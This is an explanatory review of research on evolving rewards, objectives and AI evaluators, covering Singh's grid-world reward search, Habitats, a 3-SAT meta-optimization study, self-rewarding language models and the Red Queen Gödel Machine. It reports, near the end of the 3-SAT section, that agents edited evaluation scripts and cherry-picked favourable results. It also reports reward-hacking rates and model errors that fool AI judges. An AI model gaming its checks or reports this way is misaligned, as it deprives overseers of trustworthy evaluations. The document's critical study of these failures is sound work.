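One of their experiments put an agent in a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these locations changed between lifetimes. Eating removed hunger for one time step, and fitness rose by one for each step without hunger. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

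Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gains no fitness whether or not it is thirsty, yet this reward gives it 0.04 less when it is thirsty. The researchers also found the best reward that, like fitness, depended only on hunger. Every reward that beat it penalised thirst in hungry agents, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Other rewards kept agents free of thirst for longer, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

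The thirst penalty helps because the agent had to learn by trial and error, in 75,000 steps. An agent that could work out the best behaviour at once would not need the penalty, because fitness alone would lead it to the water. If the learning agent's reward depends only on hunger, it gets no sign that drinking helped until it has walked to the food and eaten, and Q-learning then passes that information back one step at a time. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately. The need for water is the same in every environment, so it can be built into the reward in advance, leaving the agent to learn only where the water is.

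The small negative values also encourage exploration. Q-learning's estimates started near zero, and future reward lost 1% of its value with each step of delay. If an agent stays hungry and thirsty, its estimates for actions it has tried fall towards −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5, while those for untried actions stay near zero, so it favours the untried ones. Rewards that gave zero for hunger did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suggest this was because they didn't encourage exploration in this way.

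A later article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the best inner reward can never lead to lower expected fitness than a fitness-based reward, because the fitness-based reward is one of the candidates. In one experiment, boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent practised opening boxes before they contained food. With the best fitness-based reward, it began to learn this only when the food appeared.

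Singh and colleagues searched by trying every candidate on a coarse scale. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, bred programs instead. Sorg's 2011 dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, is about designing rewards for limited, or "bounded", agents.

In the grid experiments, people still fixed the fitness measure, the environments, the learning method and the range of candidate rewards. The best reward also depends on the learner, so a self-evolving system that changes how it learns may need a different reward, even if its fitness measure stays the same.

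Researchers have since let other parts of the learning process change. POET, which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves environments, trains a policy for each, and transfers policies between environments. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a machine discover a learning rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. People chose the outer score for judging that rule, just as Singh and colleagues chose the fitness measure.

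### How Habitats selects rewards

In the optimal reward problem, one outer score ranks every candidate reward. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) replaces that score with competition among the rewards. Each member of the population pairs a reward, written as a Python function, with a policy trained on that reward.

1. **Train.** New policies learn from scratch on their own rewards, all with the same amount of practice. Surviving policies from earlier generations stay frozen.
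2. **Cross-test.** Every policy acts in the environment under every reward in the population.
3. **Select.** A pair survives if no other policy scores higher on its reward than its own policy does, and if its policy also beats random actions.
4. **Plan.** A language model called the Planner reads the survivors' code, the table of scores and two summary figures for quality and diversity. It decides how many new rewards to add, picks up to three parents for each, and describes the change to make.
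5. **Write.** A separately prompted model called the Mutator turns each description into code. If the code fails a syntax check or a trial run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts.

If F(i, j) is the score of policy i under reward j, pair i survives when

F(i, i) = max over k of F(k, i), and F(i, i) > F(random, i)

Suppose a population has three reward functions for arranging cards on a table. Sort rewards three cards in ascending order, Steps rewards ascending cards at equal intervals, and Triplet rewards three equal cards.

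| Policy | Score under Sort | Score under Steps | Score under Triplet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Sort | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Trained on Steps | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Trained on Triplet | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Random actions | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The Steps and Triplet pairs survive because each policy has the highest score in its own column. The system drops the Sort pair because the Steps policy scores 75 under Sort and the Sort policy only 60. The Steps policy does well under Sort since evenly spaced ascending cards are also in ascending order. But dropping the pair also discards a reasonable reward along with the weaker policy.

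The rule removes rewards that are impossible to learn in the time allowed. It also removes any reward that is the same whatever the agent does, because no policy can then beat random actions. It doesn't test whether a reward is worth pursuing. In Cart-Pole, a simulation in which a cart moves a hinged pole, one evolved reward gave points for keeping the pole hanging straight down while the cart kept moving. The usual version of the task treats a hanging pole as failure.

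Bolouri and colleagues measure the population by first rescaling each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Specialist quality is the policies' average rescaled score on their own rewards. In the example, this is (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.93. Behavioural diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two policies' rows, averaged over all pairs, and is 0.68 in the example.

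### What the Habitats experiments found

Bolouri and colleagues ran the system in a small card game, Cart-Pole and two simulated bodies called Hopper and Cheetah. They ran each method three times in each environment, for 15 generations in the card game and six in the others. One comparison method, Direct Mutation, dropped the Planner and passed surviving rewards straight to the Mutator. The other, Independent Generation, had the Mutator write new rewards without building on the survivors.

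| Average over four environments | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural diversity, final population | 0.3825 | 0.2180 | 0.1552 |
| Behavioural diversity, all generations | 0.3355 | 0.2146 | 0.1899 |
| Specialist quality, final population | 0.8533 | 0.8222 | 0.7471 |
| Specialist quality, all generations | 0.7787 | 0.8409 | 0.7400 |

Habitats had the highest final diversity in all four environments. Its lead in final quality is less certain because it comes from Cart-Pole alone, where quality averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.36 across the three runs. In the other three environments, final quality averaged 0.96 for Direct Mutation and 0.92 for Habitats.

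Specialist quality also compares policies only with others in the same population, so a policy can score a perfect 1 by being the best of a poor group. In Hopper, Direct Mutation ended every run with a quality of 1.0, yet the average number of distinct policies that beat random actions by at least half a standard deviation rounded to zero. Each policy trained for only 100,000 steps. When Bolouri and colleagues repeated the three physical simulations with 10 to 50 million steps per policy and more generations, Habitats still had the most diverse populations.

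In one card-game run, a generalist policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* beat four specialists on their own rewards, including those for sorting and for consecutive cards. The system removed the specialists, and the population's range of behaviour narrowed. In later generations, the Planner and Mutator added rewards for patterns of prime, even and divisible numbers, and the range widened again.

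A second run had a similar turnover, while the third kept a broad mixture throughout. Bolouri and colleagues present the recovery as an example of the Planner responding to the state of the population, which is plausible because the Planner had access to the falling diversity figure. But Direct Mutation and Independent Generation also add new rewards every generation, so measuring the Planner's contribution to the recovery would require a comparable takeover in a run without it.

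The researchers also tested whether the evolved policies were useful for ten unseen card tasks, chosen before evolution began, such as sorting, collecting triplets and reaching a target sum. They drew 15 policies at random from each method's final survivors and froze them. A new controller then learned which of the 15 should act at each step. It played against a policy trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

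| Controller's training | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 episodes | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 episodes | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 episodes | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

With half the training, the Habitats controller did better than the policy trained from scratch. At 10,000 episodes, it led Direct Mutation by 8.4 percentage points, or less than one task in ten. That lead came from two tasks, collecting triplets and emptying the hand quickly. On the second, Direct Mutation had the higher average score (6.55 against 6.33), but Habitats beat the policy trained from scratch in two of the three runs, and Direct Mutation did not beat it in any.

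The comparison also leaves out the episodes used to evolve the policies. Training 15 policies for 20,000 episodes each takes 300,000 episodes, not counting the policies that died, while learning all ten tasks from scratch takes 200,000. The library would therefore save episodes only if it were used for more tasks.

### What the diversity score can and cannot compare

The main limit of the Habitats results is that each method's diversity score depends on the rewards that method uses. Suppose a population has only two runners, trained to run at 5 and 6 metres per second. Each scores higher on its own reward, so after rescaling each has a 1 on its own and a 0 on the other's. Their cosine similarity is 0, so the population gets the maximum diversity score of 1, although the two runners behave almost identically.

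If a third policy, trained to stand still, is added and every reward is minus the distance from its target speed, the standing policy sets the bottom of the scale for both running rewards. The runners' scores under those rewards then look close together. The distance between the runners drops from 1 to 0.03, and the population's diversity score drops from 1 to 0.63, even though the population has gained a different behaviour.

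Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that these scores describe structure within a population and do not measure behaviour on a shared scale. They offer the ten card tasks as the common comparison. The scores can still show that a population is becoming uniform during a run, but scores of 0.3825 and 0.2180 do not mean that behaviour varies 1.8 times as much in one set of policies as in the other.

The Planner also has an advantage on this measure because it is given the current diversity score, told that a value below 0.3 risks stagnation, and told to make radical changes when quality is high and diversity is low. The comparison methods get no such guidance. Habitats therefore shows that a language model can raise a diversity score when told to, which is useful but less surprising than if diversity had emerged from competition alone.

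The choice of language model also affects diversity. In separate 30-generation runs of the card game, Habitats reached a final diversity of 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon. Bolouri and colleagues conclude that stronger models can produce broader populations. The Argon result supports this, but 3.8 Flash produced less diversity than the older 3.5 Flash, so a newer model doesn't always help.

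People fixed the survival rule, the environments, the learning method and the amount of training, and they wrote prompts that suggested objectives. The paper's clearest example of a discovered behaviour is a Cheetah policy that gallops backwards, but the description of Cheetah given to both models listed running backward as an example. The Hopper prompt similarly suggested hopping as high as possible, and one evolved reward was for exactly that. Other rewards were further from the prompts, such as one for dragging the body forward close to the ground. Bolouri and colleagues do not claim unbounded open-ended evolution, since the environments and run length were limited.

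### Forty-two objectives for one problem

Unlike Habitats, which had no particular task, *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) evolved objectives for 3-SAT, a problem where people knew what they wanted. A 3-SAT formula has N variables that can be true or false and many clauses of three terms each. A solver has to find values that make at least one term in every clause true. The paper used planted problems, which a generator builds around a hidden solution, so every problem can be solved.

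Testing a solver on large problems takes a lot of computation, and a solver that is fast on 100 variables may be useless on 1,000. The search therefore needs an objective that predicts performance on large problems from a limited number of tests. The researchers wrote one of the 42 objectives, which fitted curves to the results and extrapolated to 2,000 variables, and a language model wrote the rest. The search produced an archive of 414 solver designs, all variations on a system of equations that settles when it has found a solution.

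The system lets the objectives vote. Each one ranks all the designs, and the system measures how far every two rankings agree using Kendall's τ, the share of design pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If two objectives agree on 90% of pairs, τ is 0.8. An objective's weight, before the system scales all the weights to add up to 1, is

w = max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

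where age is the number of rounds since its creation. An objective with a median agreement of 0.8 that is ten rounds old gets 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. A new one with an agreement of only 0.5 gets 0.5, so it counts for more. An objective that tends to disagree with the rest gets nothing. Each design's consensus score is the weighted average of its ranks.

A weakness of this method is that many similar objectives can together outweigh a better one. In the final portfolio, 23 related objectives made up 55% of the total but held 74% of the weight. Another language model, called the meta-agent, periodically compares the objectives with the research goal and can raise or lower their weights. Its adjustments shifted influence towards performance on large problems, but they also raised the group's share of the weight to 90%.

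### Judging the solvers from outside

The researchers judged the solvers by two measures that the system did not choose. One was reach, the largest problem size at which a solver finishes more than half of 100 problems within a fixed number of steps. The other was the median number of steps on new planted problems. On problems with 2,560 variables, the leading design, number 340, had a median of about 655,000 steps. The original solver, after separate tuning, had solved fewer than half of its problems after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

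That improvement came from the search as a whole, so it doesn't show whether evolving the objectives helped. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran further searches of 166 new designs each, all starting from a solver with a reach of 453.

| What guided the search | Reach after 56 designs | Final reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolving objectives, with meta-agent | 905 | 1,280 |
| Evolving objectives, without meta-agent | 905 | 905 |
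| Fixed human-written objective, run 1 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Fixed human-written objective, run 2 | 640 | 640 |

The fixed human objective produced both the best and the worst result. Its successful run also found the fastest solver, which needed about 497,000 steps with 2,560 variables. With 1,810 variables, it needed 68,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for design 340. One or two runs per method are too few to show which kind of objective guides a search better on average, but a badly chosen objective clearly does harm. In a shorter search that rewarded only the share of problems solved at 320 variables, reach never rose above 453, because solvers all received the same score once they succeeded at that size.

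There is better evidence that the evolved objectives improved the ranking of finished designs. The human-written objective ranked design 247 second, although it had only been tested on problems with up to 320 variables. Its results on those problems fitted a smooth curve almost perfectly, so the extrapolation to larger problems looked excellent. The consensus ranked it 172nd because later objectives gave more credit for actually solving large problems. This is one example from the archive, but it is the kind of error the researchers had hoped a portfolio would correct.

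The evolved objectives also shared a weakness. They all scored designs only on problems with a planted solution, so agreement among them could not show how much the improvement depended on planting. On hard random problems without a planted solution, design 340 did not reach a larger size than the tuned original, and it needed more steps at that size, about 124,000 compared with 71,000. More objectives of the same kind would not have helped, but a different set of test problems might have.

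People wrote the research goal, the initial objective and the formula for combining votes. They also fixed the schedule of tests, partly because, in preliminary experiments with more freedom, Zhang and colleagues saw the system's goals drift and saw agents change evaluation scripts and pick out favourable results.

### Better objectives or only more varied ones

An objective can be judged better only by a standard outside itself. Singh and colleagues used a fitness measure as that standard, and agents trained with a reward found by search scored clearly higher on it than agents whose reward simply copied fitness. This is good evidence that search can improve an inner objective once people have fixed the outer one, though only in tiny worlds where the researchers could test thousands of candidate rewards.

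The 3-SAT experiments also had an outside standard, the researchers' own measure of a solver's reach, and the objectives moved closer to it. Early objectives extrapolated from small problems, while later ones rewarded the largest size a solver had actually handled. But the research goal in the meta-agent's prompt already included a focus on large problems and a warning that results on small ones could mislead. The language models turned that advice into more precise formulas rather than discovering a goal that people had missed.

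The evidence mostly supports the claim that Habitats produces more varied policies under a survival rule that people wrote. A fairer test would pool equal numbers of rewards from all three methods, so that none could dominate the scale, and score every final policy on every reward. If Habitats policies still differed more from one another, their variety would not depend on the choice of rewards.

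Bolouri and colleagues would reply that variety is the right aim when nobody knows which abilities will be needed, and that a single known task calls for ordinary training instead. This is a reasonable defense of the system, but it makes the kind of variety important. The survival rule treats a policy that drags itself along the floor and one that runs efficiently as equally successful, provided each is the best at its own reward. Which of them is useful depends on tasks that people choose later, and the ten card tasks are only a small sample of these. The card tasks also resemble the patterns that the card-game prompt suggested, so results on them are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task.

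## Evaluators that change along with the agents they judge

Habitats lets rewards compete, but its rule for choosing which ones to keep never changes. In other systems, the evaluator changes along with the agents it judges. Agents may learn to exploit a fixed evaluator, or all score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. But an evaluator that changes freely may drift towards approving whatever the system already produces.

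*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed reviewer stopped being useful. One agent wrote scientific papers and another accepted or rejected them. By the end of the run, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers. A reviewer that accepts a share p of papers gives different verdicts on two random papers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% if it accepts half of them, 9.5% if it accepts 95%, and zero if it accepts them all. When it accepts them all, its verdicts can't be used to select the better papers, even if some are much better than others.

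### How co-evolution fails

In co-evolution, two or more populations evolve together, and each one's scores depend on the others. Nobody needs to supply a fixed standard, and the competition gets harder as the competitors improve. But because scores depend on the current opponents, they can rise without any real progress.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used simple number games to show how populations can cycle when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and a match compares only the number on which the two players differ less. If A is (1, 6), B is (4, 5) and C is (2, 4), then A beats B and B beats C on the second number, while C beats A on the first. If each new champion only has to beat the previous one, the champion can change from B to A to C and back to B, while the sum of the champion's two numbers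 goes from 9 to 7 to 6 and back to 9. Watson and Pollack distinguish between performance measured against other players and performance on an external measure, such as this sum.

Co-evolution can also fail to distinguish better agents from worse ones when either the evaluators or the agents get too far ahead. If every agent fails or every agent passes, selection has no basis for choosing among them.

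In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described a third failure, the mediocre stable state, in which both sides settle into behaviour that suits them and stop improving. *Co-evolutionary Learning* (Sklar, Blair and Pollack, 1998) proposed software tutors that keep learning while they teach. Such a tutor could reach this state if its score is the share of questions its students answer correctly, because asking easier questions raises both its score and theirs. Someone would have to test the students on questions the tutor didn't choose to discover that nobody is learning much.

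### Models that train on their own verdicts

A language model can grade the answers used to train it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. Training made the answer with the highest average grade more likely and the one with the lowest less likely. The updated model wrote and graded the next round of answers.

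With GPT-4 as the outside judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over three versions. Yuan and colleagues report that it also became better at grading, but not at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they expected the gains to level off. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each round of training.

Later methods keep the loop but change how the model grades. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that each round of the original method is supposed to improve both the answers and the grading. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

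Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested what happens when the grading starts out less reliable. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely and measured how often its verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's. With no verdicts altered, agreement rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, and the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. They then flipped some verdicts. When initial agreement was 80.6%, the answers barely changed over three rounds. When it was 72.1%, the share of good answers fell by 13.3 points.

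To measure how much of this damage the changing judge caused, Zhu and colleagues compared it with a frozen one. Both versions started with the same update on the corrupted verdicts. After that, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 with the frozen judge. When initial agreement was 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one. This is direct evidence that a judge can amplify its own errors when it shares weights with the model it trains. However, the tipping point differed for a smaller model. GPT-5 also supplied the standard for both answers and verdicts, so these figures don't show what people would have thought.

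A more specific concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier evidence of it and focuses on what happens when an optimiser relies on a biased judge. Even a small bias can matter in that case. Suppose two writing styles are equally good and each makes up half the population, but the judge picks its own style in 52% of direct comparisons between the two. If the system repeatedly compares two random members and copies the winner, the judge's style makes up about 98% of the population after 100 generations.

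Not every judge shows such a bias. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used one judge from the Claude family and one from the GPT family to decide whether agents had hacked their rewards. The differences in how they treated their own families were −0.82 and +2.51 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. But detecting cheating may leave less room for taste than judging prose. In some runs, agents also had to assess the validity of their own experiments before submitting them. Reward hacking occurred in 56.3% of those runs and in 55.6% of runs without self-assessment.

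*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that when a model trains against a judge with no reference answers, the errors it learns can also fool judges from other model families, so switching to one of those judges may not solve the problem. Telling the judge to work out the answer again did not remove these errors.

Retraining a judge can also reduce a bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers repeatedly collected preferences between a trained model's answers, retrained the reward model on them, and trained the original language model again. A bias spread rapidly to almost every answer in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, most of the added comparisons were between two answers that both showed the bias, so preferring one no longer rewarded it. But the model's win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

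*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a version of self-rewarding in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer earns the higher reward. A guarantee of progress on this reward therefore helps only when the model's most likely answers tend to be good. The survey *Agentic Evolution* similarly concludes that, across the field, signals a system produces for itself bring diminishing returns without independent checks and can get worse with each round.

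### One frozen evaluator at a time

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) lets evaluators change, but only at set times and only if they do well on an outside test. Its name comes from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each member of its archive has task agents and a meta agent, as a hyperagent does, along with evaluators.

1. **Freeze.** The system chooses one evaluator and keeps it unchanged for a whole period, called an epoch. All task agents therefore face the same judge.
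2. **Search.** The meta agents produce new versions of both the task agents and the evaluators. The frozen evaluator scores the task agents. Meanwhile, the system tests the new evaluators, called challengers, on an anchor of human labels or objective results.
3. **Compare.** At the end of the epoch, each evaluator gets a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor. An evaluator that was right on 80 of 100 items gets about 0.73, and one that was right on all five it tried gets 0.61.
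4. **Replace.** The challenger with the highest estimate takes over if it beats the current evaluator. In a tie, the current one stays.
5. **Erase.** After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest.

Suppose a coding agent's patches passed the benchmark's tests on six of ten tasks, and the code reviewer accepted nine of the ten patches. When a new reviewer replaces the old one, the system erases the nine acceptances but keeps the six test results. It also keeps the agent's code and patches, so the new reviewer can grade the saved patches if the search returns to that agent. When Iacob and colleagues left out the erasure step, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, because the old reviewer's verdicts continued to dominate.

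The gap between possible replacements doubles each time, which limits how often old work has to be reassessed. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, reassessing every affected score at every checkpoint would take at most 24,576 reassessments. Doing so after every evaluation would take about 75 million.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses its old utility function to judge that function's replacement. The RQGM uses the anchor instead, so an evaluator can't entrench itself by giving higher scores to successors that resemble it.

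### How much a replacement can lose

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true accuracy on the anchor, meaning its accuracy if it judged every item. Let b(e) be the system's estimate, which is within η of Q(e) for every candidate. The guarantee takes three steps:

- Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η, because the estimate is at most η too high.
- b(new) ≥ b(old), because the new evaluator has the highest estimate.
- b(old) ≥ Q(old) − η, because the estimate is at most η too low.

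Together, these give

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Suppose η is 5 percentage points. The old evaluator's true accuracy is 80%, but the system estimates it at 75%. A challenger with a true accuracy of 71% is estimated at 76% and replaces it. Accuracy falls by nine points, just inside the limit of ten. If every candidate judged every item on the anchor and the system compared the exact results, η would be zero and each new evaluator would be more accurate on the anchor than the one it replaced.

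Such losses can add up if the system makes fresh estimates at each replacement. Every replacement can then lose up to 2η, so five replacements could lose 50 points in this example. If the system instead keeps the estimate it used to select the current evaluator, each successor needs a higher one, so even after many replacements the current evaluator is at most 2η worse than the first. The RQGM keeps its earlier anchor results and adds to them, which should make large cumulative losses less likely.

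The bound is loose when a candidate has few results. The evaluator that was right on all five items gets an estimate of 0.61, but its true accuracy could be 100%, so η could be as large as 39 points. The cautious estimate still helps in practice because it prevents a barely tested challenger from winning through a few lucky answers.

### Results with changing evaluators

Iacob and colleagues compared the RQGM with a similar search that used fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the RQGM's best coding agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the baseline's passed 75.0%, both using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The same model in a standard scaffold passed 68.8%. But there were only 28 held-out tasks, so the RQGM led the baseline by just two, 23 to 21. If two equally good agents got different results on only two tasks, there would be a 50% chance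 that the same agent passed both. On Polyglot, the RQGM led by about three tasks out of 166, but it used fewer tokens to find its best agent.

The difference was larger in paper writing. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the best RQGM writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. Each writer produced 100 papers.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | RQGM writer at similar search cost | Best RQGM writer |
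| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reviewer prompt from Sakana | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer published with *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the RQGM | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The RQGM still leads when its own reviewer is excluded, with its best writer averaging 43.7% against the baseline's 25.7%. But all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, the same model that wrote the papers, so they may share its biases. They also accepted very different shares of the same 100 papers, from 5% to 86%. The results show that GPT-5.5 favored the RQGM's papers under several sets of instructions, but not that the papers were better science.

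In mathematics, the choice of grader changed which system scored highest. The best RQGM agent's proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing human-designed system and 3.73 for the baseline search. Without the RQGM's own grader, the averages were 4.03, 4.08 and 3.60. The human-designed system also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of gradings compared with 48.3%.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. They reused the robot reward-design task from *Hyperagents*, with walking as the task during the search and jumping as the final test. In the RQGM runs, they added obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. The robot's average torso height in the final test was 0.365 metres with this curriculum and 0.306 without it. All five runs with the curriculum produced a jump, compared with three of five without it.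 These results support changing an objective during a search, but people had designed this change in advance.

### Correcting leniency towards AI-written papers

The reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues call this self-preference and use an adversarial pool to counter it. After each replacement, the pool consists of the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted. Later reviewers get credit for rejecting them:

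Q_P = ½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

Suppose reviewer A is right on 76% of the accepted papers and 92% of the rejected ones, and rejects 20% of the pool. It scores 0.38 + 0.23 + 0.05 = 0.66. Reviewer B is right on 62% of the accepted papers and 98% of the rejected ones, and rejects 70% of the pool. It scores 0.31 + 0.245 + 0.175 = 0.73 and wins, even though A is right on 84% of a balanced set of human papers and B on 80%.

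The accuracies in this example follow from the reported results. Before the replacement, a leading RQGM reviewer judged 84% of 100 held-out human papers correctly and accepted 42. The reviewer selected afterwards judged 80% correctly and accepted 32. Conferences had accepted half of the papers, so the new reviewer wrongly rejected 19 good papers, up from 12, and wrongly accepted one weak paper, down from four. It accepted 29% to 31% of AI-written papers, nearly the same rate as for human ones, but partly because it had become harsher on human papers too.

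Equal acceptance rates are also the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good. If the AI-written papers are much worse, a reviewer that accepts 30% of them is still too lenient. If some are excellent, the pool penalises reviewers for recognising them.

The pool weakens the guarantee as well, because the score that determines replacement now changes over time. Iacob and colleagues therefore subtract a further term, δ, for the largest change in any evaluator's score between one objective and the next:

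Q_next(new) ≥ Q_current(old) − 2η − δ

The pool counts for a quarter of the score, so replacing it can change a score by up to 25 points. With η at 5 points, the bound allows a loss of 35 points. Older co-evolution research tried to prevent cycling by keeping successful opponents from many earlier generations. The RQGM's pool contains only what the latest outgoing reviewer accepted, so a weakness that one reviewer corrected could return later unless the anchor also detects it.

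### What accuracy on an anchor leaves open

Iacob and colleagues chose every anchor, but the labels came from several sources.

| Evaluator | Anchor used to choose it | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper reviewer | 100 papers, half of them accepted | Past accept-or-reject decisions |
| Proof grader | 100 proofs from Olympiad problems | Human graders |
| Code reviewer, Polyglot | 100 proposed code changes, half of them accepted | Human code reviewers |
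| Code reviewer, DeepSWE | 114 patches written by language models, half of them correct | The benchmark's tests |

These labels are proxies too. As in the paper-review task from *Hyperagents*, a reviewer that perfectly matches past decisions will repeat any bias in them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if their anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to the standards it contains.

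The guarantee also covers only the items on the anchor. A reviewer could get a perfect score on the anchor by judging every human paper correctly, even if it misjudged every AI-written one. The baseline's reviewer, for example, had the highest accuracy on held-out human papers, at 88%, but accepted up to 86% of the AI-written ones.

DeepSWE allows a better check, because the benchmark's tests show which of the patches the search produced were correct. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times. Every reviewer before the last accepted over 80% of the failing patches, even though some had scored higher on the anchor than their predecessors. The best coding agent appeared after only three replacements, so the reviewers' verdicts probably did little to guide the search towards it. Evolving a reviewer may still have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both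 coding and reviewing.

The last reviewer was better at telling correct patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that both it and earlier reviewers judged, it accepted 47% of the correct ones and 19% of the failing ones, compared with 89% and 85% for its predecessors. Greater strictness alone would not explain this. If a reviewer randomly rejected enough of the previously accepted patches to lower its acceptance of correct ones to 47%, it would still accept about 45% of the failing ones. But the last reviewer rejected more than half of the correct patches, so a search that relied on it alone could discard good agents.

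To test whether a better evaluator also produces better agents, researchers could copy the archive when an evaluator is replaced, then continue one copy with the old evaluator and the other with the new one. They would then compare the resulting agents on tests that neither evaluator influenced, over enough runs to rule out luck.

For paper writing, someone would first have to supply the missing labels. Experts could judge a sample of AI-written papers without knowing which reviewer had accepted them. If the new reviewer agreed with the experts more often than the old one did, on both good and bad papers, that would be evidence that it was better. Iacob and colleagues did not show any of the generated papers to human reviewers.
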